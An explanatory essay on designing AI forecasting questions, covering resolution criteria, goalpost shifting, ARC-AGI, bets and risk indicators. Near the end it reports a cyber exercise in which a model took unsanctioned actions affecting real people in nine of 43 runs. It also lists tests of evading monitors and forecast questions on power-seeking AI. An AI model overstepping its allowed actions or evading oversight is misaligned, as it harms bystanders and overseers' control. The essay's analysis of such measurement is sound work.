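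A moderator suggested copying the criteria of *AGI When?*, which relies on a long Turing test with expert judges. Those criteria were still marked as a draft, and one of its traders doubted that anyone had planned a test. Another option was the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a remote employee's job. One trader objected that such a worker might do its job without learning from experience, which would make the markets easier to resolve as Yes. Another trader argued against cancelling the markets, since that would take back profits people had already made.

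The moderator had bet heavily against AGI arriving soon and disclosed the conflict of interest. The moderator thought everyone agreed that AGI would at least have to pass a rigorous Turing test. A trader disagreed because many humans would fail one.

The criteria depended partly on RemNi's intentions, which only RemNi knew, so the problem arose without anyone behaving badly. Naming a second resolver would have helped only if the description had been clear enough for that person to use.

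### Olympiad gold in July 2025

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold-medal cutoff. Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own.

Questions with the loosest wording were easy to settle. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved as Yes for mathematics, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also counted the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) recorded a correct forecast and avoided arguments about official grading by citing Google's score.

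Rules on access led to different answers. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that some outsiders be able to run the model, and resolved as No on 29 July. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open in August, with an estimated date of August 2026.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard but had taken up to three days on some problems. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* therefore gave the AI only as long as human competitors get. OpenAI reported that its model met this limit, working in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools, and writing its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

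A rule on the form of the proof could exclude the same result. The IMO Grand Challenge proposed that the AI receive each problem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and return a proof that Lean could verify within ten minutes. The AIMO Prize requires proofs that people can read, but the AI must win in an AIMO-approved competition and its makers must share it publicly. Proofs written in English by a private model meet neither set of rules.

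The prediction market Polymarket asked whether "any AI" would win IMO gold by the end of 2025, but the resolution sources it named, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, had stricter rules. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows No selling at 99.9 cents on the dollar, despite July's results. Polymarket reused the wording for 2026, and Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows Yes at 82 cents in June of that year. Traders may have expected an AI to win under the stricter rules, or expected a resolver to ignore them.

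A question about whether AI would solve the hardest problem at the International Math Olympiad by 2025 would have resolved differently from one about whether it would win gold. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the first a 4% chance and the second 8%, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Models won gold in 2025, but all of them failed problem six, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

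Christiano's forecast was part of an informal bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, who put the chance at 16% or more. The Manifold market on the bet would resolve as Yes if either man acknowledged success. Traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano said it could not, and later set terms for conceding: the AI had to exist before 15 July 2025, was allowed to write either formal or ordinary proofs, and would get no partial credit. Requiring the AI to predate the contest also guards against training on the answers. A named person can clear up such points in a few sentences if they are still available and willing to reply.

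### When AI does something and when someone certifies it

A question about a capability can resolve years late if it depends on a slow institution. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers one of its Millennium Prizes for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, but its rules require that the solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years pass after that, and that mathematicians generally accept the result. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010.

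OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. Even if a journal had published it that day, the Clay Institute could not award a prize before September 2028, and Todd expects formal validation could take several years. The question "Will the Clay Institute award a prize for an AI's proof by the end of 2027?" was therefore almost certain to resolve as No, however good AI became at mathematics.

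Checking a proof by computer is a faster way to certify it than waiting for a whole field to accept it. After a proof assistant verifies the proof, people still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem as the institute posed it, but that takes much less time. A question can also use two deadlines: "Did an AI produce a proof by 31 December 2026 that the institute accepts by 31 December 2032?" Forecasting would close at the first deadline, and the resolver would wait for the second.

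Questions that ask for a date need the same care. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), a Metaculus question about the International Olympiad in Informatics, resolved to 3 February 2025. No Olympiad was taking place then, so the date must come from a report of the result. A forecaster who expected the feat in 2024 could be right or wrong depending on which date is used.

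### From a slogan to a finished question

"AI can do AI research" is true or false depending on what counts as research. AI agents already manage many short research tasks but do badly at designing new evaluations. A first draft replaces the slogan with a quantity:

> Will an AI complete at least half of a set of week-long AI research tasks by 2028?

This settles what "do" and "research" mean, but not which systems count, how much help they may have, or whether "by 2028" includes 2028.

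> Before 1 January 2028, will one AI system, released or internal, complete at least half of 40 week-long AI research tasks, with one attempt at each, no human help and at most $5,000 of computing per task?

The second draft specifies the system, the test conditions and the deadline. But a company could still choose 40 convenient tasks and grade its own results, and the draft has no rule for what happens if no one runs the test.

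> Will an independent test show one AI system completing at least half of its week-long AI research tasks before 1 January 2028? METR or the UK AI Security Institute must run the test and publish the results by 30 June 2028. Before running the system, the testers must choose at least 40 tasks from real projects at AI companies, each of which took an experienced researcher 30 to 50 hours. The system may be released or internal, and several models count as one system if no person chooses between them during a task. The system gets one attempt at each task, with no human help and at most $5,000 of computing at list prices. A task counts as completed if at least two of three outside researchers, who do not know whether a person or an AI did the work, would accept the work without changes. A test's date is the date of its last attempt. Platform staff resolve the question using the published report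 and any corrections that appear by 31 July 2028. One qualifying result is enough for Yes. If there are qualifying tests but no such result, the answer is No. If there is no qualifying test, the question is void.

The third draft specifies who chooses the tasks, who judges the work, which date counts and what a missing test means. Staff could resolve it in about 15 minutes, because the testers would have done the difficult part. The choice of source is realistic, since METR published an assessment in November 2026 of AI's effect on research at Anthropic. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) cites that assessment as a sign of progress in automating AI research.

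The rule for what happens if nobody runs the test can change the forecast more than anything else in the question. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that some system could pass and, independently, a 30% chance that either organisation will run the test. The right forecast is 60%, because the question is void if the test isn't run. It would be 18% if the question resolved No in that case. The 60% forecast leaves out the chance that the test is run, so a platform should ask about that separately.

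Luck also affects the score. A system that succeeds at 40% of such tasks in the long run would still reach 20 out of 40 about 13% of the time. Adding tasks would reduce that chance, but each task needs about a week of a researcher's time.

### Whether precise wording loses the point

People who care about the slogan may feel that the finished question no longer reflects it, because a system could complete well-defined, week-long tasks and still be very bad at deciding what to study. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question "misaligned" when its letter diverges from its spirit, but accepts a substitute measure that gives enough information about what the question's author cares about. The week-long tasks probably meet that standard, since a system that could do them would be a valuable researcher even if people set its agenda.

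A judged question would stay closer to the slogan. A platform might ask whether at least five of seven named researchers will agree, in July 2028, that an AI system could have done most of a typical research engineer's work by the end of 2027. The question writer doesn't need to list edge cases, because the panel can handle them as they arise. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* describes this as a choice between writing the details upfront and stating principles that someone applies later.

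When judges decide the outcome, forecasters have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology. The creator of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* planned to resolve the question using his own view and that of most industry experts. He more or less expected weak AGI by then but bet on No because he doubted that the experts would recognise it. One trader compared asking industry experts about AGI to asking a car salesman how good the car is.

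The options given to a panel matter as well. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI in 2030. *A major flaw* objects that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. If progress fell short of all three scenarios, panellists would still have to call it "slow". The institute's report also treated the expected shares as probabilities, but a forecaster who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" has not given rapid progress a 30% chance.

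Asking both questions is better than choosing between them, as long as the platform scores them separately and the panel can't overrule the test. Suppose forecasters see a 60% chance that a system passes the test and a 30% chance that the panel votes yes. Then they must think that if a system passes, the panel is at least 50% likely to vote no. This would show readers how far forecasters trust the test. And if nobody runs the test by June 2028, the panel can still vote in July.

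## Keeping the target fixed while the technology changes

Even if everyone interprets a question the same way in 2026, by 2028 it may no longer measure what its author cared about. AI might pass the test without the ability the author had in mind, or companies might train their models to pass it. The author then has a good reason to write a harder test, but may also be tempted to deny that AI passed the old one.

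### Revision and goalpost shifting

An author who revises an indicator honestly keeps the earlier pass on record, explains what it failed to show and applies the new criteria only from then on. An author who shifts the goalposts changes the verdict on a past result, or gives a new standard the old name so that readers don't notice the change.

Suppose a critic says in 2024 that winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would take real creativity, and AI wins gold in 2025. If the critic responds, "The Olympiad needed less creativity than I thought, so I'll watch open problems instead," they are admitting a mistake and revising their view. If they respond, "It trained on thousands of problems, so it didn't really win," they are shifting the goalposts, because their original claim had no condition about training.

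### The AI effect

Tasks often stop counting as signs of intelligence once machines can do them, a pattern known as the AI effect. Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he had once thought chess required thought, but now realised it didn't.

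Hofstadter had been wrong about chess, but he was right that Deep Blue won without general intelligence. The machine searched about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. Critics made a similar argument against the Turing test. Ng (2026) writes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that programs in the Loebner Prize needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than they needed intelligence.

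The AI effect becomes unfair to AI when a critic dismisses every success as mere search or memory without saying which success would count. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, had long argued that large language models mostly retrieve patterns from their training data. When OpenAI's o3 did well on his first benchmark in December 2024, he called the result "surprising and important" and said people would need to update their intuitions about AI (quoted in Willison, 2024).

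### Shifts in both directions

The tasks Gary Marcus sets for AI have become harder over time. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk to bet on his forecast of AGI by 2029. Marcus had listed five tasks, including understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and AI had to manage three. By December 2024, Marcus had agreed on a list of ten tasks with Miles Brundage, and AI had to manage eight. Four of the ten demanded the ability of the most accomplished people.

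Marcus raised the standard openly, before AI had met the old one, and both lists remain public. The change would become goalpost shifting if AI managed three of the original five tasks and he cited the longer list to say nothing had happened. The two standards are far apart. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance in January 2025, while a related question gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. The later deadline explains only part of that gap.

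Ng complains that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify the promise by setting a much lower bar for AGI. Alan D. Thompson lowered the bar in his AGI countdown when he declared that a robot had met the coffee test, although nobody had shown that robot making coffee.

In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. That forecast missed, and in August 2026 he predicted that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says Musk essentially just pushed back the date. Musk also changed the target. The new forecast covers every digital task but leaves out physical work, so the two forecasts need separate scores.

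People can also relax a criterion in good faith. Ajeya Cotra forecast about a 20% chance that in 2026 AI would write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper. *Hurtling through 2026* records the forecast as ambiguous, but also as "beaten in spirit". Because Cotra published both verdicts, readers can use whichever suits their purpose.

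### Safeguards

Five precautions make a quiet change difficult.

1. Date and archive the criteria. Save a copy on a site that the author doesn't control.
2. Lock the version. Name the benchmark's version, its set of tasks and the harness, because "85% on ARC-AGI" could refer to three different tests.
3. Give a reason for every change, and keep the old text visible beside the new.
4. Resolve open questions under their old wording. A better wording belongs in a new question, since people who forecast on the old one never agreed to it.
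5. Set a retirement rule in advance. For example: "We will stop using this test as our headline figure once systems from two developers pass 90%, and will run it alongside its successor for another year."

A drawback of the fourth precaution is that forecasters may spend years on a question that everyone knows is no longer useful, as with the Atari game in Metaculus's question on weakly general AI. But the platform can immediately open a better question and let the old one run.

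### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's benchmarks are an example of planned replacement. In versions 1 and 2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Version 3 uses short games without instructions.

| Version | What it was meant to test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Inferring a new rule from a few examples | About 20%, 2020 contest | 87.5%, o3, December 2024 |
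| 2 (March 2025) | Combining several rules over more steps | 24%, 2025 contest | 91.25%, 2026 contest |
| 3 (March 2026) | Exploring, setting goals and planning | 0.26%, best AI at launch | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 |

Version 1 of ARC-AGI lasted five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% within the contest's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credited version 1 with pinpointing the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

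The contest's organisers had set the grand prize score at 85% on version 2. Nobody reached it in 2025, so they kept the contest open for another year, as they had promised. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, wrote in January that the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly an engineering problem. They were right. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks in December. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with an open model on four modest processors, and attributes the result to many small design and training choices rather than a single breakthrough.

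Scores on version 3 rose much faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published about two months after the launch, reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% even with the standard harness, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize.

Whether anyone has beaten ARC-AGI-3 depends on how "beaten" is defined. The standard in the foundation's paper is that an AI must match human efficiency averaged across all the private games. But Astra's scores come from a semi-private set, which the organisers use to test commercial models. The best contest entry scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed.

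ARC-AGI's designers have been open about their plan to keep replacing the test. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported in March that they intended to release a new version every year up to the fifth. Their definition of AGI, the ability to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, has stayed much the same since 2019. They describe each version as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, so a new version doesn't contradict the old one.

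The designers of such a series might run out of puzzles that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard. This is the answer to the objection that no score could ever show that AGI had arrived, because a new version would always follow. Version 4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test the creation of new ideas. If ordinary people can't do its tasks either, the series will no longer be a fair measure of the gap between people and AI.

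### Linking an old test to a new one

The contest's best score fell from 53.5% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 because the organisers switched from version 1 of the test to version 2, not because the systems had got worse. To compare the two years, a designer needs results from models that have been run on both versions, and these exist for three small models.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in log-odds |
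|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% | 2.24 |
| Vakde's model | 44% | 7% | 2.35 |
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% | 1.79 |

Chollet and colleagues give the scores for the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC, and the other pair comes from Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. The average difference in log-odds is 2.13. A score of 24% on version 2 has log-odds of −1.15, and adding 2.13 gives 0.98, or about 73% on version 1. On that scale, the best score therefore rose from 53.5% to roughly 73%. Using the smallest difference in the table would give an estimate of 65%, and using the largest would give 77%.

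Three models are too few to establish a link, and all three learn mainly during the test. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text beforehand, might show a different gap. Vakde's score on version 1 also comes from public tasks, while the contest uses private ones.

A link to version 3 would be harder still. Models that score below 1% provide almost no information about how the scales correspond, so a designer has to make the link after models do moderately well on the new test but before they all score near the maximum on the old one. The percentages also have different meanings, because versions 1 and 2 count solved tasks while version 3 also scores efficiency. *Schema* (2026) describes the penalty for using more actions than the human baseline as quadratic, so an agent that needs twice as many actions on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it. Since version 3 is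 also meant to test extra abilities, it is better to start a new series than to force the results onto the old scale.

### Goodhart's law and held-back tests

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The same applies to a published indicator, because companies that want a high score will train for it.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how AI can supply the practice material. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones, has it solve them, checks the answers by computer and trains on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, little in the secret ones is new to the model.

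The foundation believes this happened to versions 1 and 2, perhaps unintentionally. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt gave no key and never mentioned ARC. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't prove that the training inflated the score, since the public puzzles exist for people to learn from.

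Designers can respond by holding some tasks back and making them different in kind from the published ones. Version 3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The semi-private set is a compromise, because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company's servers, where they could leak. The private tasks avoid that risk because they are used only on models that the organisers can run offline, but the leading companies don't hand over their models.

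Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions or to check that nobody has changed the test. A designer can solve the second problem by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the test file. Once the test is released, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches, since any change to the file would change the code.

Ng suggests that a judge invent a job lasting several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, and reveal it only when the test begins. This way, companies can't prepare for that job. The judge should give the same job to several systems and some skilled people, because results from different jobs wouldn't be comparable.

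### Public bets

A bet protects its criteria differently, because the two sides want opposite answers and neither can change the wording alone. This only works if somebody accepts the bet. Marcus twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet on his forecasts. According to Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, an investor raised the first offer to $10 million. Musk didn't respond to either offer.

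Some bettors choose official statistics to avoid arguments. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so recovering from a slump doesn't count toward the 15%. If output per person fell by 10% and then grew by 15%, it would be only 3.5% above the peak.

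Clear figures can still give the wrong answer. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* uses company revenue because it is public and verifiable. One bettor put his chance of losing at about 4%, mostly because a single company might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage used judgement rather than statistics. If AI can perform eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to break even. But both men have promised to donate their share regardless, so the result affects only who picks the charity.

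A panel chosen by mutual agreement will decide what was technically feasible at modest cost, so a task can count even if nobody has tried it. The budget suggested in the terms is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The systems may be adapted to particular tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Likely status |
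|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | No public test of the whole task | Hard to judge |
| Answer subtle questions about a new novel | Perhaps achieved by the end of 2025 | Probably met |
| Write *New York Times*-quality obituaries without inventions | Models still invent facts | Hard to judge |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Strong results on ARC-AGI-3's games | Close |
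| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Software can check that cited cases exist | Probably feasible |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Some week-long programming tasks completed | Hard to judge |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No convincing example | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No convincing example | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Proofs of famous open problems in mathematics | Disputed |
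| Convert written proofs into a form computers can check | AI has done this for new results | Probably met |

The entry on reading a novel follows *2025 in AI predictions*, which judged that AI could perhaps pass that task by the end of 2025 but could not do any four of the ten. On programming, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that AI completed week-long tasks in the MirrorCode benchmark but failed the hardest ones. These results don't show that the code was free of bugs. Testing can never fully establish that, so the judges will have to decide how thoroughly to check for them.

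In September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That is defensible if a task counts only after a convincing public demonstration, since nobody has tested most of the tasks as written. But under the terms, a task counts if it was feasible with a reasonable budget, and by that lower standard zero is probably an underestimate.

Brundage still needs the judges to decide almost every close call in his favour. If they accepted the six easier tasks and the conversion of proofs, AI would have seven. The eighth would have to be a book, a screenplay or a scientific discovery. The best candidates are in mathematics, but the wording requires "little or no human involvement", and Faisal describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the work of Levent Alpöge with Claude. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model and may fit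 better. The judges would then have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a "scientific discovery", and whether it is of Nobel calibre when there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

Marcus and Brundage have handled changes to the terms well. They marked in the text where they had clarified the obituary task, and they made the proof task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The proof task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the literature. Under the amended terms, an AI must convert 20 out of 20 papers into a form that computers can check, and the papers must build on mathematics that is already in that form or that a few extra pages would supply. This is still strict, since a system that succeeded on 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of converting all 20. The amendment leaves the number of extra pages "TBA", and they would do better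 to set it before anyone runs the test.

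## Choosing indicators that bear on risk

None of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet involves breaking into a computer network, helping someone make a pathogen or evading human oversight. Either man could therefore win whether or not AI becomes far more dangerous. Most public indicators share this limitation because they were designed to measure how close AI is to matching people, not how much harm it could do.

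### General ability and danger

A system can be far from some definitions of AGI and still be dangerous. In September 2026, Alan D. Thompson's countdown still needed a robot that could do multi-step assembly, and Metaculus's strong AGI question still needed one that could build a model car. Neither skill is necessary to attack a hospital's network. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity.

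Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They attribute this partly to how hard it is to agree on what a milestone means. Governments may also have been right not to react, since a model that passes a law exam doesn't give anyone a new way to cause a catastrophe.

The main argument for tracking AGI is that an AI able to do almost any job could also do AI research, and might then improve itself very quickly. If that is the concern, it makes more sense to forecast the automation of AI research directly than to ask about Winograd schemas and an Atari game.

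Danger also depends on safeguards and on how well potential victims can defend themselves. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations for 11 months, until April 2026. A test of the models' biology knowledge would have given the same score with the filters on or off, so an indicator of a dangerous capability needs a second indicator that measures whether the safeguards work.

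### Five capabilities and their measures

Analyses of catastrophic risk mostly single out five capabilities.

| Capability | Best current measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Outside estimates of how much faster a company's models are improving | Most of the evidence is confidential |
| Cyber offence | Exercises in which a model attacks a test network | The network may be easier to attack than a real one |
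| Help with biological weapons | Trials comparing people who work with and without AI | Nobody can safely test the whole process |
| Long autonomous action | METR's time horizon, about a working week in November 2026 | Few test tasks are much longer than that |
| Evading oversight | Tests of whether a model can do a forbidden task without a monitor noticing | The model may recognise the test |

The cyber exercises are the easiest to score. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network, and it either succeeds or fails. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran such a challenge 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. The institute tested the model without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release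 models, so the result shows the model's own capability rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and in nine of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The exercise therefore produced two indicators, one of skill and one of conduct. If the runs are independent, nine out of 43 is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%.

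Biological risk is harder to measure because it depends on uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. Suppose that 30% of volunteers complete a laboratory planning task using only the internet, and 45% complete it with a model's help. With 50 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 34 percentage points. A trial of that size could not rule out that the model made no difference, even though its best estimate is a 50% increase in successes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the company's strong biological safeguards.

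### Information value

A designer who can track only a few indicators can compare them by information value, which is how much learning an indicator's outcome is expected to change one's estimate of the answer to a larger question. One simple way to calculate it is to square the change in the estimate under each outcome, then average the squares, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and is considering two indicators.

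| | Indicator A | Indicator B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it occurs | 20% | 95% |
| Risk estimate if it occurs | 15% | 5.1% |
| Risk estimate if it doesn't | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Expected squared shift | 0.0025 | 0.00002 |

For A, the calculation is 0.2 × (0.15 − 0.05)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.05)², which is 0.0025. For B, it is 0.95 × (0.051 − 0.05)² + 0.05 × (0.031 − 0.05)², or about 0.000019. A is therefore about 130 times as informative as B.

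B might be a new record on a popular benchmark. Almost everyone expects it, so seeing it happen teaches them very little. They would be more surprised if it didn't happen, but that is too unlikely to add much to what they learn on average.

A dramatic event can also have low information value if it is improbable enough. If A had only a 1% chance but would still move the estimate to 15%, its expected squared shift would fall to about 0.0001, 1/25 of the original figure.

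The two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average to the current one. For A, 20% of 15% plus 80% of 2.5% is 5%. A forecaster who said "15% if it happens, and still 5% if it doesn't" would contradict themselves, because those answers imply a current risk of 7%. People often forget that the absence of a warning sign should reassure them a little.

The expected shift is easier to interpret as a share of the total uncertainty. With a risk of 5%, the maximum score is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, which an indicator would reach only if it showed for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Indicator A scores about 5% of that maximum and B about 0.04%.

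### The Conditional Trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute looked systematically for questions that would help forecast whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters.

1. Each person gave a probability for that outcome in a one-to-one interview lasting about an hour.
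2. The interviewee then named events that would change the estimate, usually by tracing a path of increasingly strong warning signs towards 2100. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.
3. A team of writers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions with resolution criteria. They adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was too certain.
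4. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the extinction risk if it did or didn't happen.
5. The researchers compared 13 of the resulting questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that result was not statistically significant.

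| Question | Origin | Share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take basic rights or services from many people, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.37% |
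| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| Parity between human and machine intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Restrictions on computing | Platforms | 0.13% |

The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor has unusually careful rules, but its outcome would hardly change these forecasters' view of extinction risk.

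The interviews also show that frightening events can be defined precisely. The question on rights and services resolves as Yes if, for example, AI systems in one country freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The question on power-seeking requires that developers try to disable or destroy an AI at a cost of more than $5 million after it does something like infiltrating key systems or acquiring significant resources.

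The comparison was somewhat generous to the new questions. The platform questions were included because many people had forecast on them, and they weren't written to predict extinction. The eight superforecasters also spent no more than a minute on each forecast. Their answers record how much they expected to change their minds, which could differ from how much they actually will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030.

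Even the best question resolved only about 6% of the uncertainty, and its warning would come very late, after AI had already killed many people. Information value doesn't measure how much time is left to act. The question on pathogens resolves much less uncertainty, but it concerns a capability that would exist before anyone used it, and it still scored about five times as high as the best platform question. A designer could also ask forecasters for the expected time between each indicator and the harm, and rule out any indicator that gives less than a year's notice.

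All of this depends on conditional forecasts, which are difficult for people and machines. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It also points out that a conditional forecast isn't a causal one. Revenue from deep learning may be a good sign of rising risk because capable models earn money, but it doesn't follow that taxing the revenue would make the models safer.

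Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put four of the most informative questions to the public, along with the extinction question. Users can also forecast extinction assuming that the event in each of the four questions does or doesn't happen. As opinions change, anyone can recalculate the information value by putting the published medians into the formula above.

### What would change people's minds

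Experts and superforecasters valued different questions. The superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical about extinction, learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts, who put the risk at 17% on average, gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI (making it reliably pursue the aims they intend). The samples were small, and the experts leaned heavily towards concern, with 13 of the 21 putting the chance of extinction above 10%.

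The institute found a similar division when it brought sceptics together with people who were worried about AI. The sceptics were generally not persuaded by theoretical arguments, but said they would change their views if AI demonstrated dangerous capabilities in the real world. The worried group would be reassured if several more years of progress passed without such capabilities appearing. A well-publicised test for these capabilities would therefore matter to both groups.

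An indicator can inform both sides without bringing them closer. Suppose an event would move a sceptic from 1% to 6% and a worried expert from 20% to 25%. They would still be 19 points apart. If the aim is to settle an argument, the designer should ask both sides for their conditional forecasts beforehand and look for events that would narrow the gap.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity rating

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds that are supposed to trigger stronger precautions. These thresholds have an advantage over most public indicators because the companies have already decided what should happen when a model crosses one.

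OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached "critical" in cybersecurity, the level at which it could potentially break into well-protected systems unaided.

A forecaster could ask, "Will OpenAI rate a model as critical in cybersecurity before 1 January 2027?", which is easy to resolve from the company's announcement. "Will an OpenAI model be able to break into well-protected systems by itself?" is closer to what matters, but most outsiders can't answer it because they can't use the model without its safeguards. The word "potentially" adds to the difficulty, since OpenAI can apply the rating to a model that has never carried out such an attack.

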